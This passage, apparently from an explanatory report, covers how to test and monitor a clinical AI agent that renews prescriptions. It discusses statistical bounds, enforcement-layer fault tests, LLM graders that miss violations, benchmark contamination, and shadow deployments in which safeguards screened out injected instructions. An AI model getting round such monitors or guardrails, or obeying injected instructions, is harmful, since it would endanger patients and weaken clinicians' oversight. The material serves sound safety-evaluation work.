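To find the highest violation rate compatible with a test that found no violations, the tester sets (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solves for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the answer is close to 3/n. After n tests with no violations, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. One violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

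| Independent tests | Bound after no violations | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The 300 swelling cases therefore suit the clinic's target of a missed-emergency rate below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the clinic would need 30,000 tests without a miss. Few clinics could write and score that many conversations, which is a practical reason to enforce the limits that are most dangerous to breach in code that a tester can check branch by branch.

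A zero-violation requirement can also reject good agents. Suppose the clinic allows no violations in 3,000 tests, to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing. If the clinic instead runs about 7,750 tests and allows up to three violations, the agent's chance of passing rises to 46%. The confidence level is the same, so the extra tests benefit the developer more than the patient.

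Developers who fail will try again, and this can make a passing result unreliable. If they fix the fault and rerun the same 3,000 cases, a clean result shows that the known fault is gone, but not that the rate is below 0.1%, because they have now adjusted the agent to those cases. Using new cases avoids this problem, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has about a one in twenty chance of passing each fresh test, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The clinic should therefore ask how many times the developer ran the test, as well as for the last result.

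The uncertainty threshold needs a different criterion because some wrong decisions are inevitable. Suppose a clinic is testing the claim that the agent's selective risk is at most 2% when it decides at least 80% of in-scope cases. At 80% coverage, 1,250 cases give about 1,000 decisions. Twenty errors would be an observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the clinic can accept no more than 12 errors. An agent with a true risk of 1% would pass this test about four times in five. The clinic must also set the threshold on one group of cases and test it on another, because a threshold may fit the cases used to set it better than it fits new ones.

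Each of these bounds applies to the test as a whole. If only 40 of 3,000 clean tests involved a pregnant patient, the bound for pregnant patients is about 7%, not 0.1%. The clinic has to decide which patient groups need their own claim before it writes the test cases.

### Why twelve wordings are not twelve tests

The arithmetic above requires independent tests, so rewording 250 patients twelve ways each is not a substitute for writing 3,000. A language model can do the rewording quickly and spare people tedious work, but an agent will tend to pass or fail all versions of a case together. For example, an agent that doesn't recognize a tight throat as a possible reaction to lisinopril will probably miss it in all twelve versions.

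If all twelve versions of each case give the same result, 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the bound is 1.2%. When the results agree less closely, statisticians use a correction for clustered data. The effective number of tests is n/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of versions of each case, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. With ρ at 0.5, the effective number is 3,000/6.5, or about 460, and the bound is about 0.65%.

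A test with no violations cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every version of every case gave the same result. The cautious choice is to count only the 250 cases, not each version of them. The same applies to repeated runs of one conversation.

Rewordings are still useful for checking whether the agent behaves consistently. The FDA's paper has a separate element for this, R.1, which Innolitics says covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. A clinic might find that the agent always catches "my tongue is swollen" but misses "my tongue feels too big for my mouth" a third of the time. The clinic would then know a lot about how the agent handles that hazard but very little about how it handles others.

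Independent test cases can also be unrepresentative of real patients. Invented patients often write full sentences and mention the important symptom, while real patients misspell it or mention it after an unrelated complaint. WSGR reports that the FDA sees a role for synthetic data, simulations and virtual patients, but asks how companies should account for their differences from real data. The lisinopril clinic could start from real messages with the names removed and change only the medical facts.

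### Breaking the enforcement layer on purpose

Tests of the finished product can leave its enforcement layer almost untested. Suppose testers make 3,000 forbidden requests, the model refuses 2,990, and the order form blocks the other ten. No forbidden request gets through, but the testers have tried the order form only ten times. If the supplier later replaces the model with one that refuses less reliably, the clinic's safety will depend on an order form that has hardly been tested.

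The testers can solve this by replacing the model with a short script that submits only forms that break the rules, such as a form for 20 mg when the patient takes 10 mg, a form for a pregnant patient, or a form with last year's date. The enforcement layer should block every one. Because this layer is ordinary code, a few hundred well-chosen forms can cover every rule and the values on either side of each limit.

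Some products suit this approach well. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes a device called Unpacked, in which one layer checks each message from the patient and another checks each draft reply before the device speaks it. The language model between the two layers can be replaced. A tester could feed forbidden drafts directly into the second layer to check whether it would block them regardless of which model is used.

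The script must also give the layer bad information, since rules that work on complete records can fail on damaged ones. For the lisinopril agent, such tests might include the following.

| Fault | What the tester does | How a careless design fails | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Deletes the potassium result | The code turns the blank into a zero, which is below the upper limit, and passes it | No renewal; the agent requests a test and defers |
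| Tool failure on reading | Makes the pharmacy search time out | The search returns an empty list, which looks like a patient with no other medicines | The system treats no answer as a failed check |
| Tool failure on writing | Cuts the connection just after the agent sends a renewal | The agent sees no confirmation and sends it again | One renewal, and a check before any retry |
| Conflicting records | Enters 10 mg in the clinic's record and 20 mg in the pharmacy's | The agent picks the newer entry | Deferral, with both entries shown |
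| Loss of a safeguard | Switches off the message checker | Messages go out unchecked | The agent stops sending messages, and patients see a fixed text with an emergency number |

The second row is particularly dangerous for the woman with the potassium supplement, because the agent found the supplement only through its pharmacy search. If a failed search looks the same as one that found nothing, she gets her renewal, and the log still shows an interaction check.

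Multiplying the failure rates of a design's layers, as developers often do to defend it, usually underestimates how often the layers fail together. If a keyword filter misses 5% of forbidden messages and a second model misses 10%, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 0.5%. That is correct only if the second model catches the messages the filter missed as reliably as it catches other forbidden messages. It usually catches fewer of them, because messages that get past the filter tend to be subtle.

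A tester can check whether two layers fail independently by passing the forbidden messages that the first layer misses to the second. Suppose the first layer misses 50 of 1,000 forbidden messages, and the second misses 10% when tested alone. If the layers fail independently, the second should miss about five of the 50. If it misses 30, then 3% of forbidden messages would reach patients, six times the 0.5% expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

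Layers can also fail together because they share a source. The lisinopril agent's eligibility check and its order form both read the same medicines list, so a list that is a week out of date makes both fail. Asking the patient about new medicines might help because it draws on a different source, while a third check on the same list would not.

### Public benchmarks and automatic graders

A clinic or small company may prefer a public benchmark to writing its own test. Public benchmarks also make it possible to compare products, and Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across applications. But the FDA's paper names three problems with public benchmarks. The questions may already be in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Most models may score so highly that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The cases may also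 not resemble the patients who will use the device.

Contamination is especially misleading for tests of limits. A model trained on a benchmark's jailbreak attempts may have learned to refuse those particular requests, and would then pass without being any harder to jailbreak in general. According to an FDA summary, Dr Badano, an FDA scientist, gave a related warning in 2024 that benchmarking risks overfitting to specific data.

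WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether independent organisations could keep test data secret from developers. This would make contamination much less likely, although a developer who can submit fifty versions and see a score each time could still learn something about the hidden cases. The lisinopril clinic can keep its own test data secret on a small scale by not putting its 300 swelling messages online or sharing them with the supplier.

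Someone then has to score the conversations. If a doctor needs three minutes for each, 3,000 conversations take 150 hours. Limits on actions don't need a judge, because the clinic can check its log to see whether a renewal went out. Limits on advice are harder to score, and developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader. The FDA's paper does not rule this out. It calls for judges to be independent of both the company and the model's developer and, in a passage quoted by Innolitics, says that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

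The consultancy, which sells this type of test system, proposes that people label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and train a model to grade the rest. Engineers and radiologists would audit the grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, while a second model would check its work.

That agreement figure is not enough when violations are rare, because a grader that marks every conversation as safe would also nearly always agree with the doctors. The clinic needs to know what share of real violations the grader catches, and it can measure this by planting violations. If the grader catches all 60 of 60 different planted violations, its miss rate is below about 5% by the same 3/n rule.

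The clinic can then correct its bound. If the grader catches a share s of violations and flags none in n tests, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.11% if the grader catches 90% of violations, and to 0.2% if it catches half. False alarms are less of a problem, since doctors can read the roughly 30 conversations that a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag.

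This correction assumes that the grader detects real violations as easily as planted ones. Real violations may be harder to detect if the grader and the agent come from the same family of models, because the grader may share the agent's errors. Badano warned of a similar danger, leakage between models, when one model evaluates another. Jamil and Schmitt's automatic grader found fewer lapses than the physicians who checked the same conversations, which suggests that automatic scores can make a product look better than it is.

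### What published tests could establish

Several tests published since 2025 measure this kind of behaviour, but none reports all five measures for one agent. The table matches each test with the nearest of the five measures. Its last column shows the best bound a perfect score could have given, based on the number of distinct cases, not repeated runs or variants.

| Test | Nearest measure | Result | Different cases | Bound after a perfect score |
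|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage study of ChatGPT Health | Missed-emergency rate | 52% of emergencies rated as less urgent than they were | 60 at most | 5% |
| Jamil and Schmitt's requests for medicines | Boundary-violation rate | 26% of first answers unsafe | 500 | 0.6% |
| ClinDet-Bench, with gaps that don't matter | Over-refusal rate | At most 15% for GPT-5.2 | 94 at most | 3.2% |
| Yang and Wu's choice of deciding, asking or deferring | Selective risk | 28% at 54% coverage for Qwen | 50 | 6% |
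| Radiology workflows at the Charité | Unsafe actions | Serious error in 13.2% of runs with all safeguards | 91 | 3.3% |

None of these systems came near a 1% criterion, and they missed it by so much that the small samples hardly affect that conclusion. The last column matters for a later system that does well. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from only 60 different cases, and not all of those were emergencies. A product that got every response right might advertise an error rate below 0.3%, but if it responded the same way to every version of a case, the study could not rule out a missed-emergency rate of 5%. In the lisinopril clinic, that rate would mean one missed emergency a year.

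A benchmark can also miss an unsafe step. Ghafouri found that grading software passed runs that lacked the laboratory look-up. An agent that never checks potassium would score perfectly on such a test if all the invented patients had normal results. The lisinopril clinic can fix this in its own test by having the grader check the log of look-ups as well as the final order, and by including some patients with a high potassium result that only the look-up would reveal.

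## Confirming the limits in the clinic and after changes

The lisinopril agent could pass every test on invented patients and still do badly in its first month at a clinic. The testers chose the mix of cases, so they don't know how many real requests will fall within scope or how many the agent will defer. They wrote tidy records, but a real laboratory might report potassium as "5.9, sample damaged", which badly written code could treat as a dangerous 5.9 or discard. The testers also counted a deferral as a success as soon as the agent made it. In the clinic, a receptionist may close the deferral as a duplicate, or it may arrive on a Friday evening and wait until Monday.

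According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has said that retrospective tests and static benchmarks, the main evidence for many AI devices, are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. Its August discussion paper therefore suggests following bench tests with "clinical confirmation". Innolitics lists the paper's five forms of confirmation in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure: retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment, standardised patient interactions, clinician adjudication and a prospective study. The choice would depend on the device and its risk, and Hall Render notes that the FDA does not suggest a prospective trial for every device.

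### Retrospective evaluation and the Epic sepsis model

Retrospective evaluation runs the agent on real requests the clinic has already handled. The lisinopril clinic could feed in last year's 20,000 requests and count how many fall within scope, how many lack a test result and how many the agent would defer at a 2% threshold. It could then look up what happened to the patients.

This method can't test an agent that is supposed to ask about salt substitutes, because the clinic can't ask last year's patients new questions. The clinic must also rebuild each record as it stood on the day of the request. Otherwise, the record might include a potassium test that a doctor ordered later because she was worried, and the agent would benefit from a concern that wasn't yet in the record.

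An older case shows why a clinic should test a threshold on its own patients before relying on it. Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, missing 1,709 cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

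Changing the threshold could not have fixed this. A lower one would have caught more sepsis but flagged even more patients without it. In pairs of one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

Epic has since revised the model. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the company now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Epic had also adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Such an order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alert based on it gives the doctor little new information. The 2021 figures don't measure how well the revised version works. A language-model agent is a different kind of system, but its "2% risk" can also be wrong at a new site because the patients,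 definitions and records differ.

### A shadow deployment of an AI scribe

In a shadow deployment, the agent processes live requests while software hides its outputs from the staff giving care. This exposes the agent to faults in current data without letting its outputs influence staff.

One published example comes from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies to find out how existing rules apply to medical AI. TORTUS is a scribe whose intended purpose is documentation. It transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician must review. Its maker, TORTUS AI, wanted to know how often drafts contained what it calls scope drift, meaning unsupported statements that could affect a clinical decision.

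The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes how the company ran real consultations through a hidden copy of the system with two safeguards switched on or off. One safeguard, the Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types into a free-text box for instructions outside the product's purpose. The company used GPT-5.2 to assess whether each unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another decision. It repeated the comparison offline with simulated consultations, all of which included prompts designed to change the system's behaviour.

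| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations: notes with drift | Live consultations: notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The two safeguards together left a problem in one note in ten offline, but in one in five on live cases. When the company analysed how much of each note was affected, both safeguards made a statistically significant difference offline, but only the Shell did in 580 live consultations. Real clinicians rarely typed anything that the Context Guardrail was built to block. A developer who had tested only offline would have credited it with a benefit it did not provide in ordinary use, though it might still stop a rare deliberate attack.

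TORTUS AI ran and wrote up the study, and a language model scored the notes. Much of what the study counted as drift was ordinary fabrication. One flagged sentence recorded safety advice that nobody had given the patient, which is a serious error in a medical record but differs from an agent deciding to recommend a treatment. The hidden system stored no patient data, so nobody can reread the notes to check the scores. Since clinicians never saw these drafts, the study can't show how many of the errors they would have corrected.

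The lisinopril clinic could use a shadow deployment to measure the agent's coverage on real requests and the number of cases it would defer each day. But the agent's output would be hidden, so it couldn't converse with patients. The clinic could instead give every patient a fixed list of questions and pass the answers to the agent, which would test its decisions but not its choice of questions. Deferred cases also wouldn't enter a queue, so the clinic wouldn't learn whether anyone would answer them.

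### Actors, adjudicators and a prospective study

Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as Google's test of g-AMIE did. The clinic knows each "patient's" true condition, so it can check whether the agent notices a tight throat that an actor mentions only in her fourth message. It can also test what happens after a deferral. On Friday evening, an actor could send a request that the agent should defer, and the clinic could time how long someone takes to phone her. Actors are less useful for setting a threshold, because a hundred scripted visits are too few to measure a 2% error rate and include only problems that the scriptwriters thought of.

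In clinician adjudication, doctors judge how the agent handled real cases, with or without seeing its answer. Blinding matters because doctors who see the answer may defer to it (automation bias). In Utah's pilot, the reviewing physicians could see what the AI had decided. Adjudication can show whether a threshold is letting poor decisions through even when no patient is harmed, but it can't reveal a fact that nobody recorded.

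A single reviewer is also too inaccurate to confirm a low error threshold. Suppose the agent is wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions and a blinded doctor is wrong in 3% of cases, independently of the agent. They will disagree about 49 times, and in about 29 of those cases the doctor will be wrong. The clinic would measure an error rate of nearly 5% for an agent whose true rate is 2%. It can correct this by sending only the 49 disagreements to a panel, although the panel would miss the rare cases in which the agent and the doctor are both wrong.

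Only a prospective study, in which the agent's decisions affect patients' care and researchers follow the results, can show whether the agent, staff and queue together help patients. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the agent or continue as before, then compare high potassium results, days without tablets and unanswered requests. In Penda Health's study in Kenya, the alerts had much less effect in the first month than later, which showed how much staff behaviour can matter.

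Prospective studies are poor at detecting rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 normally suffers a serious event, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The lisinopril clinic would need more than two years to receive that many requests in total, and the supplier might retire the model before the trial ended.

### A safety case for the lisinopril agent

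Each form of confirmation supports a different claim, so the clinic needs to write down which evidence justifies which permission. Engineers do this with a safety case, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Writing one forces people to state their assumptions so that others can question them.

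Liu and Liu adapt the idea into an "autonomy safety case", which links an agent's authority to evidence from its particular deployment and to the remaining risks. They combine it with their rules for withholding, downgrading or suspending actions. A safety case for letting the lisinopril agent renew prescriptions by itself (level A3) might contain the four claims below. The figures are invented.

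| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can send only an unchanged renewal for an eligible patient | The enforcement layer blocked every rule-breaking form in the bench tests | A flaw in the code that no tester thought of, or a false fact in the record | One forbidden renewal suspends all renewals |
| At most 2% of its decisions at this clinic are wrong | A panel's review of decisions in shadow deployment | Facts missing from every record, and patient groups with few cases | Too many errors in a monthly sample return it to level A2 |
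| It sends patients with dangerous swelling to urgent care | 300 written messages, then actors | A miss rate of up to 1% | One missed emergency suspends all renewals |
| Clinicians answer its deferrals in time | A supervised month at level A2 | Holidays and sick leave | If more than 5% of deferrals wait over one working day, the clinic accepts fewer requests |

The release rule turns these claims into a decision. The clinic moves the agent from A2 to A3 only if all of the following are true:

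- In shadow deployment, the agent has decided at least 1,000 of 1,250 in-scope requests, and a panel has found no more than 12 of those decisions wrong.
- The enforcement layer has let no forbidden form through.
- The agent has missed no emergency with the written messages or the actors.
- During the supervised month, clinicians have answered 95% of deferrals within one working day.

For the stopping rule, suppose the agent decides about 1,330 requests a month and doctors check a random 100 of them. If they find four or more wrong decisions, the agent returns to A2. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail this check by chance in about 2% of months. If its error rate rose to 5%, the check would have about a 74% chance of detecting the change in the first month. The agent would make about 67 wrong decisions that month. A larger sample would make detection more likely but would take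 more of the doctors' time.

The emergency rule needs a different basis because a single missed emergency is weak statistical evidence that the agent has become worse. The clinic expects about 20 emergencies a year, so an agent that misses 1% of them has an 18% chance of missing at least one in a year. The clinic should still stop the agent after a single miss until someone finds the cause. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) more generally distinguishes statistically detectable changes from clinically important ones, and recommends that companies justify thresholds on both grounds.

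Suspension also requires staff time. If the agent goes back to A2, clinicians have 1,330 more cases a month to approve, which takes 44 hours at two minutes each. A clinic that has given those hours to other work will hesitate to apply its own stopping rule. The fourth claim has a different remedy because a downgrade would add to a queue that is already too long.

Evidence about human review can go out of date even if the software stays the same. Participants in the Airlock's workshops expected clinicians to check a reliable product less carefully over time, although the workshops did not measure this. The MHRA suggests treating oversight as variable over a device's life. Companies could track how long reviewers spend on each case and how much they edit, but these are indirect signs of careful review, because a doctor can leave a screen open without reading it.

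Because a patient's situation can also change, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a "trajectory safety case" for judging whether delegation is still justified for a particular patient. The supporting record, including unfinished tasks and who is responsible for them, would have to be preserved when the agent is updated or replaced. Otherwise, the new agent might have no record that the old one had promised a patient a potassium test.

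### Changes that reopen the evidence

The lisinopril agent's permission expires if the model, the guideline or the order form changes. That rule doesn't cover changes in the prompt or the patients, which could also invalidate a claim in the safety case.

| Change | What it could alter | What the clinic should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, deferrals and the meaning of a confidence score | Advice and emergency tests with new cases, then the threshold, then a shadow deployment |
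| Prompt | The same, usually by less | Advice and emergency tests, and a comparison of old and new versions on the same requests |
| Retrieval source, such as a new guideline or pharmacy feed | The facts behind a decision | Tests with missing, late and conflicting data, and a shadow deployment for affected patients |
| Enforcement layer | The actions the agent can take | Every rule-breaking form and simulated failure |
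| Population, such as a nursing home | The error rate at a given confidence, and the number of deferrals | Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment with the new patients |

NHS England tested some of these changes in the Airlock with Safe Summarisation, a prototype that drafts summaries of hospital stays for clinicians to review. According to the MHRA case study, the team replaced one language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a later one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran both on synthetic notes. The newer model's summaries were more complete and concise, but less readable. The team had expected that no measure would get significantly worse and that groundedness, meaning support from the source notes, would improve. Readability fell and groundedness did not change significantly, so the newer model met neither expectation, which is a reason to test upgrades rather than assume they are safe.

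The team also noted that the new model refused less often. Summaries might now include passages about overdoses or self-harm that the old model had declined to extract, and the team wanted clinicians to review those passages. A clinic whose agent had partly relied on the old model's refusals would lose that protection even if the clinic changed nothing.

Small changes to the prompt had measurable effects too. A few sentences casting the model as a senior consultant made its summaries more complete, and casting it as an administrative assistant made them more readable. These comparisons are less certain than they look, because an uncalibrated language model gave the scores. When the team ran the same notes through the unchanged system 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely. A clinic should measure this variation before judging an update, or it may mistake noise for the update's effect.

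A predetermined change control plan is meant to keep companies from putting off useful corrections, as they would if every change required fresh approval. The company agrees with the regulator in advance which changes it may make, what evidence it needs before and after each one, what counts as a pass and how it will return to the old version. UpDoc, for example, has a plan for adding insulins and languages. NHS England's draft plan covers prompts, reference data, models and monitoring settings, and blocks any change that fails its checks.

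The lisinopril agent's plan might allow clearer wording for patients, additions to the list of permitted medicines, or a new version of the same model, each with its own tests. A new drug or a change of dose would fall outside the plan because it would change what the agent is for.

The MHRA found that the technical type of a change is not enough to decide whether it belongs in such a plan. One workshop example was DeepX AI, a tool for assessing possible skin cancers. If clinicians no longer had to confirm its outputs, the risk would rise even though the model stayed the same. Small additions can also accumulate. Numan, a digital health company, presented a wellbeing coach that might later combine blood results, memory of past conversations and personal advice. Each feature seemed low-risk by itself, but workshop participants saw the product as a medical device once the features were combined.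 A plan that examines each update separately would miss this, so the MHRA recommends periodic reviews of the whole product.

UK law had no formal provisions for these plans during the tests. Draft regulations published while the MHRA was preparing its report would introduce them, but only for devices that an outside approval body oversees. TORTUS is a self-certified device in the lowest risk class, and NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation the same way, so the provisions would cover neither.

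A change plan also depends on the maker knowing when something has changed. According to the law firm Katten, monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The lisinopril clinic could do this with its 300 swelling messages. The test would reveal a sudden change in the model but not a change in the patients, since the messages stay the same.

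### Less evidence before marketing, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it reaches the market, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell links this to the difficulty of evaluating such devices in advance. Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. The agency also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this monitoring.

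Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, argues strongly for the trade. A study done months before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a small company that has no sales yet. Monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted, and it continues after the model changes. The TORTUS results partly support this, since live cases showed that one safeguard was much less useful than the simulated consultations had suggested.

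But TORTUS AI got that result from hidden outputs, which exposed no patient to the new configurations. The finding supports testing on live cases, which a company can do before marketing. The case against the trade is that patients bear the extra uncertainty while evidence accumulates through monitoring. In the lisinopril clinic, a fivefold rise in errors would produce dozens of wrong decisions before the first monthly check, and that check would miss the rise about a quarter of the time.

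Monitoring also works only if someone can recognise a failure. This is difficult with Eye2Gene, an Airlock product for inherited eye disease, because it has few patients and often no firm diagnosis to check its answers against. The MHRA adds that current monitoring rules are based on the assumption that changes are distinct and detectable, whereas some AI systems may change gradually. It concludes that monitoring should complement robust pre-market evidence, and recommends securing enough staff and money to handle any extra monitoring reports.

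The MHRA's findings come from seven products, four of which took part only through workshops, and the companies ran their own tests. The engagement lasted six months, but technical experts thought 6 to 12 months of testing would have been more suitable. The MHRA announced a third phase on 6 October 2026, according to its *AI Airlock* page. This phase is meant to allow longer tests. In the United States, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends to use the responses to its paper to inform future guidance.

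Whether the trade-off is sensible depends on the kind of error. Needless deferrals are frequent, visible and usually reversible, so a clinic can reasonably measure them after release. The clinic can learn only from real patients that many of them use a potassium-based salt substitute, but it could look for this while doctors still approve every renewal.

Missed emergencies can take months to show up in live use. If an update raised the agent's miss rate from 1% to 10% and the clinic had 20 emergencies a year, it would wait six months on average for the first miss, and would learn of it from an injured patient. If it reran the 300 swelling messages before releasing the update, it would see about 30 misses the same evening.
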